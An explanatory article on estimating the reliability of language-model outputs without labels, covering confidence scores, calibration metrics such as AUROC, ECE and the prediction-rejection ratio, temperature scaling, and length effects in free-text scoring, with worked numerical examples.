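# Estimating the quality of language-model outputs without ground-truth labels

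## What does it mean to estimate quality without labels?

People use language models to sort documents, answer questions and draft long texts, and someone then has to decide which replies to trust, which to discard and which to show first. The direct way is to compare each reply with a ground-truth label, which is a recorded correct answer or a trusted rating of quality, but most replies have no such label. Estimating quality without labels means judging replies from other evidence, such as the probabilities a model gave to its own words or the agreement between several replies to the same question.

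### Three tasks and their labels

What counts as a label depends on the task. If a model marks product reviews as positive, neutral or negative, the label for each review is one of the same three words, chosen by a person who read it. People may disagree about a lukewarm review, but once they have settled on the labels, two evaluators will compute the same accuracy from the same predictions, as the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka points out.

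Suppose a second model has to name the capital of France. The label is "Paris". Even in this simple case, comparing the model's answer with the label takes some care, because "It's Paris" is equally correct but is a different string.

A third model writes a biography. Many different texts would be acceptable, so no single recorded biography can serve as the label. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) instead labelled the individual claims in each generated biography. Annotators split the text into short statements with one piece of information each, and other annotators checked each statement against the English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant. A biography contained 26 to 41 claims on average, depending on the model that wrote it. Labelling cost about 4 dollars per biography, and would have cost 26,000 dollars for the 6,500 biographies in a later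 part of the study. These labels cover only the accuracy of the claims a biography makes, so three true sentences would earn full marks even if they omitted what made the person famous.

Cost is the most obvious reason why labels are missing. Labels may also not exist yet, as when a company invents new categories for its customer complaints and has no old complaints sorted that way. In live use, a person who asks for a capital city usually doesn't know it, so they can't supply the correct answer. Some outputs are too difficult for the available graders to check. Raschka notes that technical answers often need expert reviewers, and that reviewers can overlook errors in a field they do not know. For other properties, experts disagree about the same text. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that agreement among experts who rated summaries was 0.80 for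 faithfulness to the source and only 0.40 for relevance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

### How a model produces an answer

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A decoding rule then picks a token to add to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

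Temperature is a setting that controls how random the sampling is. At temperature $T$, the software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, while a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Any measure that counts how often sampled answers disagree will therefore give different results at different temperatures.

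The probability of a whole answer $y$ to an input $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1})$$

Here $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the answer's tokens in order, and the product is called the sequence probability. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) warns against reading it as the chance that the answer is right, because it also depends on the answer's length and wording.

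Access to these probabilities depends on the provider. Anyone can download an open-weight model and read its full probability distribution and internal states, as *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes. Providers of closed models return text and, in some cases, a few token probabilities. According to Hsiao, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens per step, GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, in certain configurations. Google withdrew the feature with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered it for Claude.

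This matters in practice because many measures need the probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) compared measures on models that locate buttons and fields on a computer screen. Thirteen of the measures it ran on open models required token probabilities, internal states or attention weights, and only eight others could also run on the three leading closed models. Researchers usually call methods that look inside the model white-box and methods that use only its text black-box. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in which black-box methods work almost anywhere but usually give coarser estimates.

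### Uncertainty, confidence and quality

Everyday speech treats "uncertain" and "not confident" as the same thing. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, separate them. Uncertainty, which they write $U(x)$, is a property of the input: it measures how widely the model's possible answers to $x$ are spread. Confidence, $C(x, s)$, belongs to one particular answer $s$. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, summed over all possible answers:

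$$U(x) = -\sum_{s} p(s \mid x)\,\log p(s \mid x)$$

The simplest confidence score is $p(s \mid x)$, the probability the model assigns to answer $s$ given input $x$. Uncertainty is zero when one answer has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra" 50% of the time, "Sydney" 40% and "Melbourne" 10%. The uncertainty for the question is about 1.36 bits, whichever answer the model gives. The confidence depends on the answer, and is 0.5 for "Canberra" but 0.1 for "Melbourne". Researchers have often used uncertainty to predict whether a given answer is right, but Lin, Trivedi and Sun found in question-answering experiments that confidence predicts this more reliably.

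Neither number measures correctness. Another model might answer "Sydney" 98% of the time, which would give it low uncertainty and high confidence in a wrong answer. Uncertainty can also be high when every answer is correct. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses the example of a request to name an animal that lives in the desert. A model with good knowledge of the subject may spread its answers over camels, scorpions and several kinds of lizard.

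Correctness is only one part of quality. In an example from Raschka, a model asked for a three-bullet summary of a technical report may state every fact accurately but leave out the report's main limitation. Another summary might cover everything but use five bullets instead of the three requested. Anyone who builds a score therefore has to choose its quality target, the property the score should predict. Correctness, support by a source and usefulness to a reader are different targets, and a score that predicts one well may not predict the others well.

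### Two sources of uncertainty

A model's answers to a question can vary because the question itself allows several answers (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). A fair coin toss, an example from *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), is purely aleatoric because no amount of training will let a model predict heads with a probability better than 50%. Questions in ordinary language can also allow several answers. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) give the example of asking when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl. The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so either year is defensible. Epistemic uncertainty arises when, for instance, a question concerns events after the model's training. More training data or access to a search engine can reduce it.

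A standard formula separates the two by comparing many plausible versions of a model. With $\theta$ for the parameters of one version and $H$ for entropy, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give it as:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x, \theta))\big] + I(y; \theta \mid x)$$

The left side is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual versions, which represents the aleatoric part. The last term measures how much the versions disagree, which represents the epistemic part. For example, if two versions answering a yes-or-no question each give "yes" a probability of one half, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one version is certain of "yes" and the other is certain of "no", the average is still one half and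 the total is still 1 bit, but all of it is epistemic.

A user normally has only one version of a language model, so there are no versions to disagree, the last term is zero, and every gap in the model's knowledge counts as aleatoric. One substitute is to train several small variants of the model, but researchers also disagree about the definitions. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, consider a learner that has narrowed the probability of "yes" to two options, 0 and 1. Its epistemic uncertainty is at the maximum if defined as disagreement between plausible models, but close to the minimum if defined by how many models remain plausible. They also cite experiments in which separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

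Two numbers that are supposed to measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately are therefore suspect. The distinction still helps in deciding how to respond, because a vague question calls for clarification, while missing knowledge calls for a search or a refusal. For this reason, *Why Don't You Know?* uses three causes of uncertainty: gaps in knowledge, questions with several valid answers, and ambiguous questions. Ambiguous questions don't fit well into the older two categories, because the ambiguity is in the question but the user can remove it.

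### How to test an estimator

An estimator is any procedure that turns a model's behaviour into an uncertainty or confidence score. Scoring one output differs from estimating a model's accuracy over a whole dataset. Braun and colleagues observe that an accuracy of 80% shows how often a model succeeds, but not which outputs are likely to fail.

Scores on single outputs are mainly used for selective prediction, in which a system keeps the outputs whose confidence passes a threshold and rejects the rest or sends them to a person. For example, an estimator might give these invented scores to six answers about capital cities.

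| Question | Answer | Confidence | Correct? | Accuracy of this row and all rows above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | 0.95 | yes | 1.00 |
| Japan | Tokyo | 0.90 | yes | 1.00 |
| Australia | Sydney | 0.85 | no | 0.67 |
| Kenya | Nairobi | 0.70 | yes | 0.75 |
| Peru | Lima | 0.65 | yes | 0.80 |
| Kazakhstan | Almaty | 0.30 | no | 0.67 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the system keeps five answers, and four of them are right. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes two of the right answers but keeps the confident mistake about Australia, so only two of the remaining three are right and accuracy falls from 80% to 67%.

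AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, without fixing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Four correct and two wrong answers make eight pairs. Paris and Tokyo score higher than both wrong answers, Sydney and Almaty, which gives four correctly ranked pairs. Nairobi and Lima score higher than Almaty but lower than Sydney, which gives two more. The AUROC is therefore 6/8, or 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

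Only the order matters here. Halving all six scores would leave the AUROC at 0.75, although a confidence of 0.475 for Paris would be a poor guide to how often such answers are right. Calibration is the property that such a change destroys: among answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error measures departures from it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses the usual recipe, which sorts $n$ outputs into $M$ confidence bins of equal width and averages the gaps between accuracy and mean confidence, giving each bin $B_m$ a weight equal to its share of the outputs:

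$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

With five bins of width 0.2, the first three answers fall in one bin, with a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.67. Nairobi and Lima share another, with a mean confidence of 0.675 and an accuracy of 1. Almaty is alone in a third, with a confidence of 0.30 and an accuracy of 0. The weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.275. With two bins of width 0.5, it would be 0.058 for the same answers, because the overconfidence on Sydney would cancel out the underconfidence on Nairobi and Lima. Using only six outputs exaggerates the effect, but Lin, Lan and colleagues report that the choice of bins can also change the ranking of methods on real data. They also point out that good calibration guarantees little by itself. An estimator that gave every answer in the table a confidence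 of 0.67 would have a calibration error of almost zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

AUROC needs a yes-or-no verdict on each output, which suits a capital city better than a biography with 60% of its claims supported. The prediction-rejection ratio accepts graded quality as well. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), a study of programs that turn sentences into graphs of their meaning, sets out the steps. Sort the outputs by uncertainty, remove the most uncertain share, average the quality of the rest, and repeat for every possible share. The area under the resulting curve is $A_{\text{estimator}}$. The ratio compares it with the area for random removal and the area for an oracle that always removes the worst output first:

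$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{estimator}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

For the six capitals, averaging the last column of the table gives 0.81. An oracle would drop Sydney and Almaty first and average 0.91, while random removal stays at 0.67. The ratio is 0.60. A ratio of 1 matches the oracle and 0 matches random removal. A negative ratio is worse than random, since the estimator tends to reject the better outputs; *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) calls this "perverse". Researchers often leave out the far end of the curve, on the grounds that nobody would reject most of a system's outputs. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) stops at 50% rejection and *Why Don't You Know?* at 75%, so their figures are not directly comparable.

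All three measures use the table's column recording whether each answer was correct. A reference-free estimator computes its score without a correct or exemplary answer to compare with, but testing whether the score works still requires labelled outputs, and errors in those labels can distort the result. The labelled outputs also have to resemble the ones the estimator will score in use. *Why Don't You Know?* tested this with 539 matched sets of questions, all checked by human annotators. In each set, one version of the question had a single right answer and another accepted any of several, such as a request to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. Averaged over five models, the 16 estimators had prediction-rejection ratios between 0.45 and 0.64 on the single-answer questions. All 16 did worse on the questions with several valid answers, with ratios between 0.26 and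 0.43. Asking the model to state its confidence in words had the largest fall, from second best at 0.61 to last at 0.26.

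## How is confidence measured when the answer is one of a fixed set of labels?

A model that sorts product reviews into positive, neutral and negative chooses from a fixed set in which only one label is right. It can't spread its probability over many correct replies, as it could if asked to name a desert animal. The probabilities of the three labels therefore contain most of the information a confidence score needs, and each standard score takes one line of arithmetic to compute.

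### Three scores from one distribution

Suppose a model gives a review a probability of 0.7 for positive, 0.2 for neutral and 0.1 for negative. With $K$ labels, and with $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ for the highest and second-highest probabilities, the scores are:

$$\text{top-label probability} = p_{(1)} \qquad \text{margin} = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)} \qquad H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

The top-label probability is 0.7 and the margin is 0.5. The entropy $H$ is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23, or about 0.80 nats, the unit for natural logarithms (1 bit is 0.69 nats). With three labels, entropy is highest when each has a probability of one third, where it equals $\ln 3$, or about 1.10 nats. Top-label probability and margin score confidence in the chosen label, while entropy measures uncertainty about the input. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026)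 describes top-label probability, also called maximum softmax probability, as the default for tasks of this kind.

Top-label probability, margin and entropy rank inputs in the same order when there are two labels, but they can disagree when there are three. Suppose a model assigns the three labels probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0 for one review, and 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 for another. The top-label probabilities are equal, but the first prediction is less certain by margin (0.40 against 0.55) and the second is less certain by entropy (0.82 against 0.61). Margin suits a choice between two close rivals, and entropy suits cases where any spread of probability across the labels is a concern.

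Because every review has the same three labels, an entropy of 0.80 means the same amount of spread for each review, and so does any threshold. The length and wording of the answer don't affect the entropy. Comparing tasks with different numbers of labels requires a correction, usually dividing the entropy by $\ln K$, which here turns 0.80 into 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison also assumes that the list of labels is complete. If a spam message appears among the reviews, its three probabilities still add up to 1 even though none of the labels fits.

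### Reading the probabilities from a language model

A language model assigns probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens, so a program has to extract the few that correspond to the answer options. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compared 30 models on 92,000 questions, used a common method for the open models. The prompt lists the options with a letter for each and stops where the answer should begin. One pass through the model gives the probability of each letter as the next token, and dividing these probabilities by their sum makes them add up to 1. If A, B and C have probabilities of 0.56, 0.16 and 0.08, with the other 0.20 on unrelated tokens, dividing by 0.8 gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

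This step hides how much probability lay outside the labels. Raw values of 0.007, 0.002 and 0.001 give the same result, although they leave 99% of the probability on other outputs. Another distortion arises when a provider returns only the most probable tokens. *MoVa* (2025), which sorted texts by moral values with yes-or-no labels, looked for the opposite label among the 20 most probable tokens. When that label was absent, the method gave the chosen label a probability of 1, treating the missing probability as zero.

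A label does not always correspond to a single token. "Yes" and " yes" with a leading space are different tokens, and *TabSHAP* (2026) adds the probabilities of such variants before renormalising. Longer labels are split into several tokens. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), for example, SUPPORTS becomes "S", "UPPORT" and "S". *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) computes the sequence probability of each such label and renormalises the results over the set of labels.

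Choosing a label by its first token alone can give the wrong answer when several labels start with the same token. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) mention bank requests with labels such as card_arrived and card_declined. Suppose "card" has a probability of 0.6 as the first token and a third label, refund, has 0.4. If the 0.6 is split equally between the two card labels, each has 0.3, so refund is the most probable label. Dhar and colleagues handle this with a tree of label tokens that branches where the labels diverge.

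The order of the options also matters. According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), earlier work found accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% across benchmarks when the options were reordered, and attributed part of the effect to a preference for particular letters. The usual remedy is cyclic permutation, which rotates the list until every option has appeared once in every position, then averages each option's probability. According to *GYROval* (2026), this takes $k$ runs for $k$ options, compared with $k!$ for every possible order, so four options need 4 runs instead of 24. The rotations also help identify less trustworthy answers without labels, since an answer that changes with the order deserves less trust. The bias may be hard to detect in strong models. *Bits or permutations?* cites a test of four commercial models that could detect it only where accuracy was between about 60% and 95%.

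### Counting repeated answers

When a provider returns only text, a program can ask the same question $N$ times with sampling on, count how often each label comes back, and use each label's share of the replies in the formulas above. If three of five replies are "positive" and two are "neutral", the top share is 0.6, the gap is 0.2 and the entropy is 0.67 nats. The other text-only method is to ask the model for its confidence, which a later section covers.

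This measure is coarse when the sample is small. Five replies spread over three labels can produce only five different entropies. The model with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would give five identical replies about 17% of the time, making the estimate zero when the true entropy is 0.80. At a sampling temperature of 0.5, it would give five identical replies about 62% of the time.

### From well calibrated to overconfident

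*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that the label probabilities of the largest models it tested were well calibrated without adjustment. This held on the multiple-choice tasks of BIG-Bench, a broad collection of tests, when each option had a letter.

Later models go through more post-training, the stage that turns a predictor of text into an assistant. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters before and after this stage, on questions with short answers. Even small models were well calibrated before post-training, but post-training could destroy their calibration. Results on lettered options in 2026 are consistent with this. Chen and colleagues report that Google's open model Gemma-4-31B gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of questions, while its accuracy was 74%.

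Models that reason before answering are more accurate and often more overconfident. Chen and colleagues measured both effects with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth (1 for the right label, 0 for the others). With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.14 if the first label is right and 1.14 if the second is, so confident mistakes raise the score the most. When the open model Qwen3.8-27B could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, its accuracy rose from 70.2% to 75.6%, but its average confidence rose from 81.4% to 97.4% and its Brier score worsened from 0.391 to 0.430. Fu (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, had already found that reasoning raised the confidence of seven models across 57 subjects, and raised it more for wrong answers than for right ones.

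This seems to happen because the answer follows text that already argues for it. The probability of the letter B then shows how well B fits the reasoning, but gives little information about whether the reasoning is sound. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested an extreme case with models that answer questions about images. After reasoning and answering once, the models did both again with the earlier text in view, and their confidence rose to nearly 100%.

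Confidence measured within a single run can be too high. Sampling several complete runs avoids this problem because each run can reason differently, but the measured confidence may then be too low. On school mathematics problems, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that the most common answer was almost always right but led the other answers by only a small margin.

Further training can also improve the probabilities. Decision-2.0-Vega-27B, a version of Qwen3.8-27B that returns option probabilities directly, had a Brier score of 0.343 in the tests by Chen and colleagues and was 2.9 points more accurate than the original without reasoning. *GLiDE* (2026) explains how such training can work. The model learns partly from the correct option and partly from a teacher model's probabilities, such as 0.70, 0.05, 0.25 and 0, which show that the third option was plausible and the fourth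 was not. One of the teachers reasons before it answers, but the model is trained on its probabilities and not on its reasoning.

### Temperature scaling

A cheaper repair leaves the model alone and rescales its output. Temperature scaling divides the logits $z_k$, the model's raw scores for the labels, by a single number $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$q_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j/T)}$$

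The operation is the same as for sampling temperature, but here it corrects the reported confidence without changing the chosen label. With $T = 2$, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) describes the usual way to fit $T$, which is to minimise $-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln q_{y_i}(x_i)$ over $n$ examples with known labels $y_i$. This sum is larger when the correct labels get lower probabilities.

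Fitting the temperature requires labels because a confidence of 0.7 is too high if such answers are right half the time and too low if they are right 90% of the time. Since there is only one number to fit, a small labelled set can be enough. Dhar and colleagues used the labelled examples that a prompt often already contains. For Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, temperature scaling cut the average calibration error over eight tasks from 25.7% to 9.1%, and a small separate network, trained on other models and tasks to correct confidence, cut it to 7.2%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks, the error fell from 12.2% to between 6.7% and 8.2% with temperature scaling, depending on how they fitted it, and to 4.5% with the network. But on one task where Qwen3.5-9B started with an error of only 4.9%, temperature scaling raised it to 7.0%.

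*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) fits the temperature without labels by using the model's pre-trained version as the reference. The method assumes that this version is well calibrated and requires access to it.

Calibration can improve without improving the selection of which answers to reject. With two classes, rescaling by a single temperature never changes the ranking of answers by confidence, and with more labels it can change the ranking only to some extent. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives an extreme case. A model trained by reinforcement learning stated confidences between 0.5 and 1 on medical exam questions, and the best temperature, about 48, compressed them to between 0.50 and 0.62. This improved calibration, but rejecting the least confident answers removed exactly the same ones as before.

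Improving the ranking of answers by confidence requires extra information. Eusebi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on how a model's internal state changes from layer to layer and on the model's top-label probability. They tested nine models on five sets of four-option questions and measured the error rate among the most confident answers, averaged over every possible share of answers kept. The classifier beat top-label probability in 41 of 45 cases. For Llama-3.3-70B, it reduced the average error rate from 30.3% to 10.1% on questions about summaries, but only from 1.8% to 1.4% on reading comprehension. The classifier requires access to the model's internals and thousands of answers already marked right or wrong.

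### Medical-device reports

Tests with realistic labels show which scores rank outputs well. *MADE* (Agarwal, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) used reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about medical devices that failed or harmed someone. Each report has an average of about nine labels, out of 1,154 for device faults and patient injuries. Because several labels can apply at once, their probabilities don't have to add up to 1, and each label is a separate yes-or-no question. The study tested more than 20 models on 10,288 reports from July 2024 to June 2025, and graded each output by how much the predicted set of labels overlapped with the recorded set.

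The researchers compared three kinds of score for two prompted models. Token entropy measures the spread of the next-token probabilities as the model writes its list of labels. The consistency score measures how much five sampled lists differ. Self-reported confidence is a number the model writes beside its answer. The table gives prediction-rejection ratios, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random.

| Score | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-235B |
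|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Consistency of five lists | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Token entropy multiplied by consistency | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Self-reported confidence | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Token entropy came within 0.03 of the best result without any extra sampling. Self-reported confidence was useless here, but the models gave it in the same reply as the labels, and asking for it separately might have worked better.

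Reasoning models were better at finding rare labels, but their uncertainty scores were a much worse guide to their mistakes. Token entropy's average ratio was 0.58 for models trained to write the labels, 0.45 for ordinary prompted models and 0.19 for prompted reasoning models. All three sizes of Qwen3 did worse in their reasoning versions, and the 30-billion-parameter model fell from 0.54 to 0.08. This pattern would appear if reasoning pushed the probabilities of the answer tokens close to 1, but Agarwal and colleagues leave the cause open. GPT-5 tied for the best accuracy, but they could not score its uncertainty because it returned no token probabilities.

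These scores also fail to flag labels that a language model wrongly leaves out of its list, because the model gives probabilities only for the labels it includes. A conventional classifier has one output per label, so it can flag both wrongly included and wrongly omitted labels.

### Grades and other ordered labels

School grades are ordered labels, but the usual confidence scores ignore the order. Five gradings of 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 have the same entropy as 3, 3, 3, 0 and 0, although the disagreement in the second set is far more serious. Variance is higher for the second set, but it treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 2 to 3.

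*How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 measures of uncertainty on 14 sets of student answers, graded from 0 to 3 or 0 to 4. Each of 14 models graded every answer five times, under three styles of prompt. Four of the measures use how often each grade was given: entropy, the share of the most common grade, the gap between the shares of the two most common grades, and the number of different grades. The other ten compare the explanations the models wrote with their grades.

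Counting labels worked better on average than comparing explanations. When measures were ranked by AUROC from 1 (best) to 14, entropy averaged 4.7 and top share 4.8, while the best comparison of explanations averaged 7.0. The gap narrowed when the test took account of the size of each grading error, with entropy at 5.4 and the best comparison of explanations at 6.7. Average ranks reflect how often a measure beats the others, but not by how much. In a closer look at two public datasets, counting worked better for the weakest grader, Stable LM 2, but comparing explanations worked better for the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash, whose explanations were more coherent.

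### Answer instability

In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) called the entropy of repeated answers "answer instability" and tested it on 130 prompts with four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They sampled five replies to each prompt at a temperature of 0.7 and took the most common answer as final. AUROC for detecting errors ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

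The figure was 0.66 on multiple-choice questions, 0.68 on school mathematics and 0.96 on instructions such as writing a sentence without digits. The 0.96 is weak evidence about estimation without labels, because a program had to check whether each reply obeyed the rule before counting it, and that check already shows whether the reply is correct. The study also reports that instability matched semantic entropy, a measure that groups answers by meaning, but the two calculations were practically the same on these tasks.

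In 421 of the 520 combinations of prompt and model, the model gave the same answer all five times, and 9.5% of those answers were wrong. In the other 99, the error rate was 61.6%. Keeping only the unanimous answers would raise accuracy from about 81% to 90.5%, but it would reject 19% of the combinations and still keep 40 of the 101 errors.

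## Why do classification measures fail on free text?

The scores in the previous section rely on a short list of possible answers, each with one fixed form, and usually only one is right. A model that writes freely can give the same answer in many wordings and at many lengths. Several different answers may be right, and a long text may be right in some places and wrong in others. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

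### One answer in many wordings

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France, and it can reply "Paris", "It's Paris", "The capital is Paris" or "Lyon", with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy of the four strings is 1.28 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four options, and the most probable string has a probability of only 0.4. But the first three strings mean the same thing. Adding their probabilities gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for Lyon, with an entropy of 0.33 nats.

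In a labelling task, a program can combine variants such as "Yes" and " yes" because the labels are fixed in advance. Free text has no such list, so the program has to determine whether two replies mean the same thing, which the next section covers. Counting identical replies doesn't help, because five sampled biographies of one person will almost always be five different strings. Each then has a share of 0.2 and the entropy is 1.61 nats, whether the biographies are accurate or invented.

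### Why long outputs look uncertain

Each extra token multiplies the sequence probability by at most 1. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give a sequence probability of 0.08, while three tokens at 0.8 give 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 would keep the short output and reject the long one, even though every token in the long one has a higher probability.

The usual remedy is length normalisation, which averages the log-probabilities over the $n$ tokens instead of adding them up:

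$$\bar{p}(y \mid x) = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

The long output now scores 0.95 and the short one 0.80, so the order is reversed. Perplexity, another common score, is 1 divided by this average. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls length normalisation an ad hoc heuristic that became popular after a 2020 paper. The normalised scores are not probabilities. If the two outputs were rival answers to one question, their scores would add up to 1.75. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) points out that the model does not sample its responses according to these normalised values, so results that depend on sampling probabilities no longer hold.

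Averaging also hides doubt about the one word that matters. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", with a probability of 0.99 for each of the first five words and 0.4 for "Sydney". The sequence probability is 0.38, close to the 0.40 for "Sydney" alone, but the average (geometric mean) is 0.85 because it includes five words that carry no information about which city is the capital. *LBR* (2026) found this problem in models that recommend products by writing their titles. Tokens that are almost certain once the title has begun, which earlier work called "ghost tokens", raise the average for long titles. Removing the averaging eliminates this advantage but brings back the preference for short titles.

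Two other effects distort the average. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) found that tokens late in an output tend to have higher probabilities. After the twentieth token, the average log-probability rose by about 0.15 for every ten tokens, which multiplies a typical probability by 1.16. The way a model splits words into tokens also affects scores. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested whether models scored the grammatical sentence in a pair higher. "Himself" took two tokens and the other reflexive pronouns took one, which biased the summed scores. Averaging made a different set of pairs unreliable because the grammatical sentence had an extra word, and a model that had not learned the rule appeared to pass.

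A weighted average can reduce the problem of uninformative words. TokenSAR, described in *Addressing Pitfalls*, leaves out each token in turn, measures how much the meaning changes, and gives more weight to tokens whose removal changes it more. If "Sydney" received a weight of 0.8 and the other five words shared the remaining 0.2, the sentence would score 0.48 instead of 0.85. The quality of the weights depends on how well a second model compares meanings.

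Experiments disagree about whether plain averaging helps. Switching to averaged log-probabilities lowered the AUROC of *UMAS* (2026), a method for systems of several language models working together. On the single-answer questions in *Why Don't You Know?*, sequence probability had a prediction-rejection ratio of 0.58, compared with 0.56 for perplexity. The study of multimodal models found little difference on short answers, but the averaged version was the best method it tested on long ones. This pattern makes sense because short answers differ little in length, so averaging has little to correct.

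### Removing the length trend

*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the length effect remains after averaging over tokens. On German-to-English translations by Llama 3.1 8B, uncertainty based on the summed log-probability rose with length, with a slope of 0.445. Perplexity and the average entropy per token fell with length, with slopes of −0.076 and −0.113. Averaging therefore reversed the trend instead of removing it. Translation quality hardly changed with length, so neither trend reflected quality.

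Their correction fits a straight line that predicts the uncertainty $u$ of an output $y$ from its length $|y|$, then subtracts the prediction:

$$\hat{u}(y) = \alpha|y| + \beta \qquad\qquad u^{\text{deb}}(y) = u(y) - \hat{u}(y)$$

The result shows whether an output is more or less uncertain than is typical for its length. In the earlier example, the negative log-probability is 2.56 for the fifty-token output and 0.67 for the three-token output. If the fitted line were $0.06|y| + 0.3$, it would predict 3.30 and 0.48. Subtracting these predictions would give corrected scores of −0.74 and 0.19, so the long output would count as less uncertain. Fitting the line requires a set of outputs with their uncertainty scores, but no labels.

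Length is sometimes related to quality. In the same study, accuracy on school mathematics fell as solutions became longer, probably because harder problems need more steps, while longer news summaries scored slightly better. For such tasks, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line, $\hat{q}(y)$, that predicts quality from length, and subtract it as well. This restores the part of the trend that reflects quality, but fitting the second line requires labelled outputs.

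For summed log-probability, the correction raised the prediction-rejection ratio on translation by an average of 0.09 to 0.18, depending on the measure of translation quality. It added only 0.03 on summaries and nothing on mathematics. For perplexity, it raised the ratio on mathematics by 0.09. It made little difference for a score based on the overlap between sampled outputs. This fits the explanation, because that score had depended little on length.

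Output length alone can be a strong predictor of errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used it to predict errors on competition mathematics and measured AUROCs between 0.838 and 0.929 across eight models. On other data, the figures fell by 0.079 to 0.220. Some signals that seemed different from length predicted errors only because they were correlated with it. Counting expressions such as "maybe" and "wait" in the outputs of Qwen3-8B gave an AUROC of 0.807, but removing the effect of length lowered it to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing.

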